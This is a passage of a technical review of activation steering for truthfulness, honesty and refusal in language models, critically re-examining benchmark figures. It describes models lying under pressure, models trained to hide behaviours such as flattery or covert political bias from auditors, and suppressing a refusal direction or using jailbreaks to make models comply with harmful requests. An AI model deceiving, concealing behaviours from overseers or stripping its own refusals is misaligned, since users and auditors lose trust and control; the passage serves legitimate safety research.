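where a is a head's output, Q is the matrix that converts it to the length of the residual stream, and θ is zero for heads outside the top K. Multiplying by σ makes α mean the same thing in every head, namely a number of standard deviations. Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so this leaves most of them alone but pushes the chosen ones very far outside their usual range.

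The added vector never changes, so the sum of the Q(ασθ) terms in a layer is a constant. An engineer can compute it once and store it as the layer's bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds to its output. This edit changes the model's parameters but has the same effect as steering, and the edited model needs no extra computation or special code. Li and colleagues released a version of Llama 2 edited this way.

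The probes showed that only some heads carry much information about truth. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, while the best, on a head in layer 14, was right on 83.3% of held-out pairs. That accuracy is a little less impressive than it looks because false answers outnumber true ones, so always guessing "false" would be right about 56% of the time. The data were also split randomly by question–answer pair rather than by question, so different answers to the same question could appear in both training and validation data.

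Li and colleagues also tried steering all the heads, which gave a true × informative score of 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for steering only the top 48. Steering individual entries of the heads' outputs, chosen from anywhere in the model, scored 39.2% but disturbed the model much more, with a KL divergence of 1.95 instead of 0.27.

### What it gained on TruthfulQA

In the paper that introduced inference-time intervention, the method raised LLaMA-7B's true × informative score from 30.5% to 43.5%, using 5% of the questions as training data. Few-shot prompting, which puts example questions with true answers into the prompt, scored higher with the same amount of data, at 49.5%. Using both gave 51.4%, about two points more than prompting alone.

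The gains were larger on the two fine-tuned models, Alpaca and Vicuna. For these models, Li and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation, taking directions from each half of the questions and testing them on the other half. Alpaca went from 32.5% to 65.1%, and Vicuna from 51.5% to 74.0%. Steering also changed Vicuna's predictions a great deal on ordinary web text unrelated to the benchmark, with a KL divergence of 1.41, compared with 0.40 for LLaMA-7B in the 5% test.

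The abstract describes the Alpaca result as a rise in "truthfulness" from 32.5% to 65.1%, but these are the true × informative scores. The scores for truth alone were 32.7% and 66.6%. The gap between the two measures is trivial for Alpaca but larger for steered Vicuna, which scored 88.6% for truth alone and 74.0% for true × informative.

A useful control was to push the same heads in random directions, which gave 31.2%, hardly different from no steering. The gain therefore depends on the direction and isn't a side effect of disturbing the model. The choice among sensible directions mattered too:

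| Direction (LLaMA-7B, two-fold test) | True × informative | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% | 0.00 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives paired statements logically consistent truth values, without using labels for which statements are true. Steering with the probe weights worked much less well than steering with the difference in means, as expected from the two-number example of probe weights. However, each direction had its own best strength, and the difference in means also tolerated much stronger steering.

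The multiple-choice scores are weaker evidence of a large gain in truth. In the 5% test, LLaMA-7B's true × informative score rose by 13 points, but the share of questions on which it preferred the true answer (MC1) rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. Adding steering to the few-shot prompt left multiple-choice accuracy at 32.5%. In the two-fold tests, accuracy rose by about 3 points for LLaMA-7B, 4 for Alpaca and 6 for Vicuna. MC1 can miss improvements, since a true answer can become much more probable and still come second. Even so, such small changes would be surprising if steering had made the model favour true claims in general.

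### Later methods

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, changed two things. They replaced the single direction per head with several, made by computing a false-to-true direction for each question and grouping similar ones. They also made the strength depend on the activation:

strength = α(1 − p + β)

Here p is a probe's estimate of the probability that the current activation is truthful, and β is a constant. Steering changes the activation less when p is higher.

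On LLaMA-7B, their method raised the true × informative score from 23.1% to 42.3%. Most of the gain came from using several directions. A single direction at fixed strength scored 27.6%, adaptive strength raised that to 29.7%, and several directions at fixed strength scored 40.4%.

The unsteered model scored 23.1% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 30.5% in Li and colleagues' tests because OpenAI had retired the original judge models, and Wang and colleagues used a replacement. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, and the gains don't reproduce well either. When Wang and colleagues re-ran inference-time intervention, it raised LLaMA-7B's score from 23.0% to only 28.6% with 5% of the questions, and to 29.9% with half of them. By the formula above, declining about a third of the questions at random would have raised the score to roughly 32%.

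The paper's abstract reports a 142% improvement for LLaMA, but this is the relative rise in truth alone, from 24.0% to 58.0%. The relative rise in true × informative is 83%. The paper also reports a 34% advantage over the best rival method, mean-centring. But the mean-centring row lists a truth score of 29.0% and a true × informative score of 31.6%. A product of two percentages can't be larger than either of them, so at least one of these entries is wrong. If the two scores were swapped, the best rival would be inference-time intervention at 29.9%, and the advantage would be 41%.

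Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, addressed a different weakness. Adding a constant moves the average of the activations but leaves their spread unchanged, so some end up where true answers never put them. Activation transport instead rescales and shifts each entry of the activation separately:

T(a) = ωa + β

Suppose an entry takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on false answers and 2, 4 and 6 on true ones. The difference in means is 3, and adding it to the false values gives 3, 4 and 5. Transport with ω = 2 and β = 2 gives 2, 4 and 6, which matches the true answers. The paper's printed formula for ω divides by the squared spread of the target values, but least squares requires the squared spread of the source values, so anyone implementing the method should check this. The strength λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the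 full map), so it has a natural default. The maps are fitted one layer at a time, with the maps for earlier layers already applied.

Rodríguez and colleagues report only multiple-choice scores for truthfulness. Their method raised MC1 from 21.1% to 26.0% on Gemma2-2B and from 25.5% to 33.2% on Llama3-8B, while their version of inference-time intervention reached 24.5% and 30.1%. Shifting only the mean activations, with the same layer-by-layer fitting, reached 25.1% and 32.9%, so the new idea, matching the spread as well, added less than one point on either model.

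Fitting layers one after another still ignores how a change in an early layer affects all the later ones. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained the maps for all layers together. Their method, LinEAS, minimises the total mismatch between steered and target activations across layers, with an optional penalty that leaves most entries unchanged. The main experiments cover toxic language, combinations of concepts and image styles, so they are evidence about the technique more than about truth. With 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS cut the share of toxic continuations from Gemma2-2B from 4.0% to 0.7%. It was also less sensitive to the choice of layers. At one set of layers in DeepSeek-7B, activation transport raised toxicity from 4.3% to 5.6%, while LinEAS lowered it to 2.3%. LinEAS took 564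 seconds to train, compared with 16 seconds for activation transport.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to detect differences that averages miss. If an entry of the activation is always 0 on true answers but equally often 2 and −2 on false ones, both averages are 0, so the difference in means is 0 too. The method multiplies the activation by a random matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, then shrinks the negative ones, for example to 0.7 of their size. For the entry above, this shrinking would raise the average on false answers to (2 − 1.4)/2 = 0.3, while the average on true answers would stay at 0. The method adds the difference in means in this larger space, then reverses the shrinking and the projection.

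Pham and colleagues' steering vector raised the true × informative score from 38.5% to 42.7% on Gemma-2-2B and from 34.9% to 39.1% on Llama-3-8B, in each case with the better of two ways of choosing tokens. These gains are small, and the test had only about 40 questions, because half of the original 81 were used to build the vector. With so few questions, the standard error of a truth score is nearly 8 points. The reported spread of about one point reflects only repeated runs on the same questions. Pham and colleagues also tried eleven steering strengths and reported the best, probably chosen on those same 40 questions.

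### More truth or more caution?

On Gemma-2-2B, random projection lowered the share of true answers from 70.0% to 67.5%, but the combined score rose because more of the model's answers were informative. The test prompt instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, and the unsteered model had done so often enough that only 55% of its answers were informative.

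Steering for truthfulness usually makes models decline to answer more often. Li and colleagues found that "I have no comment" became more common as they increased the steering strength α, and they advise choosing α based on how much the user wants to avoid false answers. Wang and colleagues report that in models with more than 7 billion parameters, these replies become so common that steering no longer works well unless the prompt includes examples.

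The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of each gain is caution. Dividing true × informative by the truth score gives the share of informative answers. If every uninformative answer counts as true, as "I have no comment" does, then

both true and informative = true − (100% − informative)

If the judge marked some uninformative answers false, the real share is higher. The table applies this to the two papers with the largest gains, showing each score before and after steering.

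| Test | True | True × informative | Informative (calculated) | Both (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (Li and colleagues) | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 97 → 89 | 28 → 38 |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompt (Li and colleagues) | 49.5 → 53.5 | 49.5 → 51.4 | 100 → 96 | 50 → 50 |
| Alpaca (Li and colleagues) | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 99 → 98 | 32 → 64 |
| Vicuna (Li and colleagues) | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 93 → 84 | 48 → 72 |
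| LLaMA-7B (Wang and colleagues) | 24.0 → 58.0 | 23.1 → 42.3 | 96 → 73 | 20 → 31 |
| LLaMA 2-Chat (Wang and colleagues) | 61.8 → 73.3 | 48.6 → 65.5 | 79 → 89 | 40 → 63 |
| LLaMA-65B, few-shot prompt (Wang and colleagues) | 58.1 → 72.3 | 48.8 → 50.4 | 84 → 70 | 42 → 42 |

Some of these gains come almost entirely from cautious answers that are true but uninformative. When the prompt already contained examples, steering LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-65B increased the number of true answers but, on this estimate, not the number that were both true and informative. LLaMA-13B shows the same pattern. In Wang and colleagues' test of LLaMA-7B without examples, uninformative answers account for about two thirds of the 34-point rise in the share of true answers.

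That test may be weaker still, because ten human experts rated 47.9% of the steered model's answers true, while the automatic judge rated 58.0% true. The experts and the judge nearly agreed about the unsteered model. When the human truth ratings are combined with the judge's informativeness ratings, steering leaves the share of answers that are both true and informative almost unchanged, at about 20%. Combining two graders this way is crude, but the result is a good reason not to rely on the automatic score alone.

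In Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA 2-Chat, by contrast, informative true answers increased by more than 20 points, which extra caution can't explain. The LLaMA 2-Chat result is the most convincing, because informativeness rose along with truth and the human experts also saw a clear improvement, from 57.1% to 71.1%. The Alpaca and Vicuna results are less certain. Wang and colleagues' method beat inference-time intervention in their own comparison on LLaMA-7B, yet it improved Alpaca by only 9 points and Vicuna by 6. Li and colleagues had reported gains of 33 and 23 points with the older method. The change of judge may account for part of this difference, but there isn't enough evidence to treat the doubling of Alpaca's score as typical.

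### Truth or the style of the benchmark?

The improvements from activation transport on multiple-choice questions are useful evidence because they can't come from declining to answer. They can, however, come from the wording of the options. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could pick out many of the correct options without seeing the question. In response, the benchmark's multiple-choice version was revised to offer two options per question. A steering vector built from the original answers could encode the same regularities, which would also raise scores on held-out questions from that benchmark.

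The steering vector might also push the model to contradict popular beliefs. Every TruthfulQA question invites a misconception, so the false answers tend to be what many people would say. Rejecting the popular answer is therefore nearly the same as being accurate on this benchmark, but not on ordinary questions, where the popular answer is usually right.

Tests on other question sets help to separate these possibilities. Li and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA directions and settings, unchanged, to three of them. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects). If steering had only made the model contrarian, its accuracy should have dropped.

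But these gains are weak evidence that steering made the model more truthful. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, GPT-4 wrote one plausible false answer to each question, and the model scored a point if it assigned the true answer a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%, and on Natural Questions steering moved LLaMA-7B from slightly below that to slightly above it. Differences in style between GPT-4's answers and the reference answers may have affected the model's choices. Li and colleagues think the MMLU gain is probably due in part to the similarity of its questions and answers to those in TruthfulQA, which would mean that some of what transferred was format.

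Later tests found smaller gains, and some found losses. Wang and colleagues' method added 1.9 points on both Natural Questions and MMLU. In the activation transport experiments, which used newer models, inference-time intervention lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.7 points on Gemma2-2B and 0.6 on Llama3-8B, and activation transport lowered it by about as much. The losses are small, but a vector that made models more accurate in general should not cause them.

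A more direct test would mix questions whose popular answer is false with similar questions whose popular answer is true, and give credit only to answers that are both true and informative. A vector for truth should improve results on the first kind without harming results on the second, while a vector for scepticism would improve the first at the expense of the second.

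## Steering against deliberate falsehood

TruthfulQA scores lies and mistakes alike, so a test of honesty has to compare a model's answers when it has no reason to lie with its answers when a lie would serve some purpose. Steering for honesty is meant to make these answers match, and it could succeed without making the model more knowledgeable.

### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a set of 1,500 examples around this comparison. Each example has a proposition that is easy to check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal, usually without telling it outright to lie. Belief prompts ask about the same fact neutrally. The test runs as follows:

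1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement, S.
2. Ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no one. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B. If they don't, the model has no belief on this point.
3. Have another language model translate each answer into a value of the proposition, and compare the values. If S differs from B, the model lied. If B differs from the truth, the model is inaccurate.

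In MASK, "belief" means only a consistent answer without pressure, so MASK would miss a model that also lied when asked neutral questions. It does not cover lies by omission either.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases. When the experimenters took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been true, its replies matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time, which suggests that the benchmark mostly identifies real lies.

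The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), the share of examples without a lie, so evasive answers and missing beliefs raise it. Llama-3.2-1B scores 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4%, although Llama was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of cases and Claude in 47.6%. A model without consistent beliefs can score well because it has little to contradict. Steering could raise the score in the same way, by making a model vague or damaging its knowledge. The share of explicitly honest answers is a stricter measure. Llama-3.3-70B has an honesty score of 55.1% but was explicitly honest in only 24.7% of cases.

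Ren and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing lies, neither of which came close to eliminating them. Placing an instruction to be honest before the pressure prompt raised Llama-2-7B's score by 12.2 points and Llama-2-13B's by 8.8. The other method, from Zou and colleagues, trains a small set of extra weights to reproduce the activations that an honesty vector would give. It raised the two models' scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

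### A direction for lying

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for where lies form inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In chat models, a few formatting tokens separate the user's question from the answer. They examined these tokens with the logit lens, which uses the model's final step to convert activations from earlier layers into next-token predictions. When they told the model to lie about the capital of Australia, "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared among the predictions at these tokens, before the answer began.

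To check that the formatting tokens matter, they set the feed-forward outputs at those tokens to zero. Doing this in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model answer truthfully again. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads also reduced false answers, to about the rate at which the model makes honest mistakes.

For finer control, they built a steering vector from 200 pairs of prompts, one eliciting a lie and the other the truth, by taking the principal component of the activation differences. They added it at layers 10 to 15. When the model was told to lie, honest answers rose from 20% to 60% at strength 1 and fell to zero at strength −1. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.3% to 59.7% at strength 1, a small loss relative to the gain in honest answers.

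The activations for lies were also further from those for true answers than the activations for honest mistakes were. A vector for honesty may therefore differ from a vector for factual truth, which is a reason to build the two from different data.

In these tests, however, the model was told to lie, and the contrast pairs differed in that instruction. The vector may partly encode "the user wants a false answer", in which case steering makes the model ignore the request. A second experiment came closer to testing lies with a motive. The model played a salesperson over three rounds with a buyer, and its prompt gave it an interest in selling but did not explicitly tell it to deceive. Steering towards honesty generally reduced sales. But at the same level of honesty, the model sold more when steered than when the experimenters adjusted its honesty by varying its personality prompt. Some of the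 vector's effect therefore seems to carry over to lies that the model isn't told to tell but that would help it sell.

### Spreading the push over many layers

Huan and colleagues steered six neighbouring layers, while many experiments steer one. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the push over the whole model in a bell curve. Each layer has its own direction, and the strength at layer ℓ follows

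αₗ = exp( −(ℓ − c)² / 2w² )

where c is the layer at the centre of the curve and w sets its width. With c = 16 and w = 4, layer 16 gets the full push, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of it, and layers 8 and 24 get 14%.

On MASK, this raised the honesty of Llama-3.1-8B from 20.8% to 38.0%. According to the abstract, it beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models, but the conclusion gives only five wins over single-layer steering. Mistral-7B is the clear exception. Its honesty was 18.9% without steering, 32.9% with the bell curve and 40.7% with one steered layer.

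Single-layer steering lowered the MASK scores of two Qwen models, from 27.0% to 24.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 23.4% to 20.9% for the 14B version. The bell curve instead raised them to 33.9% and 30.1%. The experimenters had chosen the layer and strength on a quarter of the MASK examples, so even a tuned setting can lower scores on the rest.

The unsteered scores are close to the shares of explicitly honest answers that Ren and colleagues found for the same models (18.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 28.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B), and far below the shares of answers without a lie. Góral and colleagues therefore seem to have used the stricter measure, which doesn't count evasive answers as honest. The final scores include the quarter of the benchmark used for tuning. This probably inflates them a little, but hardly by 17 points.

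The shape of the curve seems to matter, not only the total amount of steering. With the total held fixed, the bell curve did better on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B than an even spread over all layers, a random spread, or a block of neighbouring layers. This fits the common finding that middle layers respond best. However, the evidence comes from only two models, and Mistral's result is a good reason to include a single steered layer in any comparison.

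### Steering only the tokens that look dishonest

The bell curve varies the steering strength by layer but not by token. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instead steered one layer and decided for each token whether to steer.

Their vector comes from 50 scenarios about admitting a mistake. In one, the system prompt tells the model that it missed a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about the review. The two prompts in each contrast pair differ only in their final instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The steered model wrote both the honest and the dishonest answers, so no other model's writing style could affect the vector.

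They averaged each answer's activations over its tokens and trained a logistic regression on the averages to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. As with other linear probes, the classifier's weights w, scaled to length 1, give a direction u. The weights and the classifier's constant b give a boundary m = −b/‖w‖, the position along u at which an answer is equally likely to be honest or dishonest.

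Let ρ = h·u be a token's position along this direction. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the honest answers' positions, and Δ the distance between the honest and dishonest means. Three rules then give the new activation:

- Uniform steering: h′ = h + αΔu for every token.
- Target projection: if ρ < m, h′ = h + (μ + ασ − ρ)u. Otherwise h′ = h.
- Mirror projection: if ρ < m, h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u. Otherwise h′ = h.

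Target projection moves every token below the boundary to the same point. Mirror projection reflects it across the boundary, so a token far on the dishonest side moves a long way and one just below the boundary barely moves. Suppose the honest mean is 3, the dishonest mean is 1 and the boundary is 2:

| Starting position | Uniform (α = 1) | Target (α = 0) | Mirror (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
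| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 3.9 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The token at 2.6 already looks honest, and only uniform steering disturbs it.

Stronger steering than this worked best. On Llama-3.3-70B, Herbster and colleagues chose α = 4 for uniform steering and mirror projection, and α = 36 for target projection. At these strengths, mirror projection moves the example token from 1.5 to 5.5, well past the honest mean, and target projection aims 36 standard deviations beyond that mean. This is less extreme than it sounds, because σ describes averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do. Still, if σ were 0.2 in the example, target projection would move a token at 1.99 to 10.2 but leave one at 2.01 unchanged. Both selective methods did best at the highest strength tried, so even higher strengths might have worked better.

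### Gains and costs on Llama-3.3-70B

The main test used 112 new scenarios in which the system prompt told the model to deflect. A language model scored each answer for honesty from 0 to 100, and omitting the mistake counted as dishonest. Without steering, the model averaged 24 under the dishonest prompt and 93 under the honest one. The table shows how far each method closed that gap and how it did on other tests. AlpacaEval compares open-ended answers from the steered and unsteered models, so a score of 0.50 means they did equally well.

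| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | Coherence | MASK | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 53.6% | 82.2% | 0.50 |
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | 77.1% | about 69% | about 0.09 |
| Target projection | 77 | 87 | 81.2% | 65.8% | about 0.09 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 75.5% | 78.9% | about 0.42 |

Honesty rises by 38 to 53 points, with standard errors of about three points. Herbster and colleagues seem to have picked the best layer and strength on the same scenarios they report, which favours the steered scores, but the rise is still large.

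It is less certain that the vector represents honesty in general. The model has made a mistake in every test scenario, so a vector that made it confess to anything would score just as well. Scenarios without a mistake would show whether the vector makes the model honest or only makes it confess. The MASK results are some evidence against the second explanation, since most of that benchmark concerns facts about the world, where the model has nothing to confess.

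Much of the effect came from steering the prompt. When the experimenters steered only the tokens of the answer, honesty reached just 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. That would be a useful defence against a bad prompt, but it is weaker evidence about how steering would affect a model that learned to deceive in training.

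The capability results don't clearly favor selective steering. Target projection did as much damage as uniform steering on AlpacaEval, where judges preferred the unsteered answer about nine times in ten. It did more damage than uniform steering on MMLU. A coherence score of 87 did not reflect this damage because it measures fluency and structure, which a bad answer can also have.

Herbster and colleagues attribute the loss of capability to the classifier's boundary. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest accounts of mistakes, so it did not learn where ordinary text should fall. On Llama, the tokens of exam questions and everyday requests lie near or below the boundary, so target projection treats them as dishonest and shifts them by a large amount. Mirror projection shifts tokens near the boundary only slightly. It preserved capability much better, but its win rate of 0.42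 still indicates a loss, and its honesty score was 13 to 15 points lower than those of the other two methods.

Ordinary text caused fewer problems on Qwen3.6-27B. Target projection raised honesty from 31 to 66 and changed MMLU by only about 0.6 points. Mirror projection raised honesty to 54, and uniform steering raised it to 80. The losses that Herbster and colleagues describe for uniform steering on this model come from steering for compassion or from higher strengths, so uniform steering, the simplest method, may well be the one to use for honesty on Qwen.

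The evidence for selective steering is stronger on the other two targets, compassion and civility. When Llama was instructed to be dismissive, all three methods raised its compassion score from 25 to between 71 and 78, compared with 81 under a kind prompt. Uniform steering lowered its MMLU score by about 7 points, target projection by 4 and mirror projection by almost nothing. When Llama was instructed to be abusive, uniform steering at strength 3 restored civility but had an AlpacaEval win rate of 0.06, while both selective methods stayed near parity.

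Steering can also make a model repeat itself in longer conversations. In 20 scenarios of five turns each, a simulated user asked the model about one concealed part of a failure per turn. All three methods kept the model about as honest as it was under an honest prompt. The experimenters measured repetition by counting sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and short word sequences that had already occurred. The model repeated itself most under uniform steering and somewhat less under target projection. Under mirror projection, its repetition stayed close to that of the unsteered honest model. Over ten turns of steering for compassion, coherence also declined under uniform steering but held up under the selective methods.

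### Does it work on other kinds of dishonesty?

Herbster and colleagues tested the same honesty vector in four settings with different sources of deception, starting with MASK. The unsteered MASK score of 53.6% is close to the share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers that contained no lie in Ren and colleagues' tests (55.1%), and far from the share that were explicitly honest (24.7%). The steered scores therefore probably count evasions and missing beliefs as successes. Target projection also damaged the model's knowledge, so some of the rise to 81.2% may come from beliefs that became inconsistent. That can't fully explain the gains, because Qwen's score rose from 63.2% to 78.4% even though target projection barely lowered its MMLU score.

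The second setting is a version of the party game Among Us, in which two impostors win by lying to the other players, the crewmates. Without steering, the crewmates won about 49% of games. When the experimenters steered the impostors towards honesty, the crewmates won about 95% with target projection and 80% with mirror projection.

An impostor can lose because it tells the truth or because it plays badly. Herbster and colleagues left uniform steering out of this test for that reason, and they describe the two selective methods as restoring honesty "without measurable capability loss". However, their own benchmarks show a loss for target projection on Llama. The same standard should have excluded target projection, and part of its 95% may reflect worse play. The 80% from mirror projection is clearer evidence of restored honesty. Steering the impostors with a random vector that does equal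 damage to capability would show how much that damage contributes. The crewmates' win rate also rose well above its baseline on Qwen, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to worse play.

The third setting is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with the honesty vector computed from the model before fine-tuning raised its MASK score to 79.4% with target projection and 74.6% with mirror projection.

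These scores are within two points of the same methods' scores on the ordinary model, so the fine-tuning made almost no difference once the model was steered. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a vector after fine-tuning. But the misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, roughly half the original rate, so honesty steering evidently corrects factual errors more fully than bad advice. Herbster and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. However, a vector can keep working after a moderate rotation, so the result shows only that any rotation was too small to stop the vector from working.

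### Auditing a model that conceals something

The fourth setting uses steering to uncover a model's hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some versions on documents describing the behaviour and others on example conversations, then trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent serves as the investigator. It questions each model, submits ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right.

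Two of the investigator's extra tools use steering. Each shows the investigator a normal reply and a steered reply to the same question. One tool uses an honesty vector, which comes from a single pair of honest and deceptive responses. The other uses a vector that comes from forcing the model to begin its reply with words that tend to lead to a confession, and contrasting this with a bland opening.

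Honesty steering lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% of runs to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have. The investigator noticed the difference between the two replies and pursued false leads. The vector from forced openings did better and beat ordinary questioning on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

False confessions are a problem for honesty steering in general because they are untrue statements about the model itself. They also show a weakness of using a single contrast pair, since if one response admits a fault and the other denies it, their difference may represent admission more than honesty.

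Herbster and colleagues report success rates of 83 to 91% with their own vector and the selective methods, compared with 42 to 44% without steering and 35 to 39% with the original honesty tool. They credit both the new training scenarios and the selective rules. The choice of layer may also matter, since the original tool steered layer 40, while they found that honesty steering worked best around layer 26 of the same base model.

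Herbster and colleagues tested only the models trained on documents, which are easier to audit. On these models, Sheshadri and colleagues reached 83 to 87% without access to the activations. They had another model write varied openings in plain text, outside the usual chat format, and gave the investigator the hidden-behaviour model's continuations. The comparison is rough, because Sheshadri and colleagues retrained half of their models after finding an error in the training data, and Herbster and colleagues may have used the earlier versions. Even so, steering has yet to show an advantage over the best method that needs no access to activations. The models trained on example conversations would be a harder test, and testing a few models without hidden behaviours would show how often the new vector produces false confessions.

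### Giving a judge an honest alternative

A model can also mislead without stating anything false. It might invent urgency to push a purchase, or hint at expertise it doesn't have, and MASK would not detect either. Language models used as judges often fail to detect them too, partly because they are given one answer at a time, with no example of a more honest one.

In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) used steering to give a judge a second answer for comparison. Their method, JUSSA, generates this answer by applying an honesty vector to the model being judged, then shows the judge both answers. Only the original answer's score counts. They argue that steering suits evaluation better than deployment because, in evaluation, users never see a bad steered answer.

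The experimenters tested Gemma-2-2b-it, a small model. They wrote instructions that made it manipulative in various ways, and trained the steering vector by gradient descent on one example. This training raised the probability of an honest answer while the manipulative instruction was still in place. After people and a stronger judge checked the data, nine kinds of manipulation remained, with 40 questions each.

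GPT-4.1's average AUC for telling manipulative answers from honest ones rose from 0.893 to 0.946. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 0.859 to 0.929. The vector made a difference beyond providing a second answer. With all nine categories pooled, GPT-4.1 scored as follows:

| What GPT-4.1 saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.846 |
| The answer and an ordinary second sample | 0.778 |
| The answer and one written under an instruction to be honest | 0.876 |
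| The answer and a steered alternative | 0.911 |

Nearly all of the gain came from pairs that the judge had ranked wrongly on its own. On those 65 pairs the AUC rose from 0.485 to 0.815, while on the other 295 it rose only from 0.930 to 0.945. Some of the rise on the 65 pairs is regression to the mean, because pairs selected for the judge's errors should score better on a retest.

A bad reference can also do harm, even if no user sees it. The score of the smallest judge, GPT-4.1 nano, fell from 0.813 to 0.730 on detecting manipulation. The pattern reversed on a simpler task, detecting flattery in comments on poems. Nano improved from 0.709 to 0.848, while the full GPT-4.1, which already caught most of the flattery, dropped from 0.957 to 0.907. An auditor should therefore first test JUSSA with the intended judge and task, and may not need it where the judge already does well.

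Human raters found the manipulative answer worse than its steered counterpart 89% of the time on the nine retained categories, although they agreed poorly about individual cases. Steering also made Gemma mention more often that it was an AI. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may partly encode disclaimers and hedging, so the judge's scores may partly reflect a difference in style.

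## Steering refusals

Adding one vector to a chat model's activations can make it refuse almost anything. Making it refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones is much harder. Most methods developed since 2024 try to do this by steering only when a request looks harmful.

### One direction that makes models refuse

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. They kept the vector that worked best on a separate validation set and added it, unscaled, to every token at the layer it came from. The models then refused harmless requests that they would normally answer.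 The steered Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests.

Since the steered model objected to yoga as harmful, the vector may have made the request look harmful instead of just triggering a refusal. The contrast data can't separate these explanations, because the harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated the two by finding a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the formatting tokens after it. Some jailbreaks prevent the refusal even though the request is still represented as harmful in the activations. A method that tests for harmfulness before steering could in principle catch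 these jailbreaks.

### How many directions does refusal have?

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a request is incomplete or needs an ability they lack. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. On Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled directions for refusals due to missing information or ability.

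However, steering along any of these directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals differed by direction. The direction from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not human, while the direction from incomplete requests made it give short, confused replies. Joad and colleagues traced the common effect to core sparse autoencoder features that the 11 kinds of refusal share.

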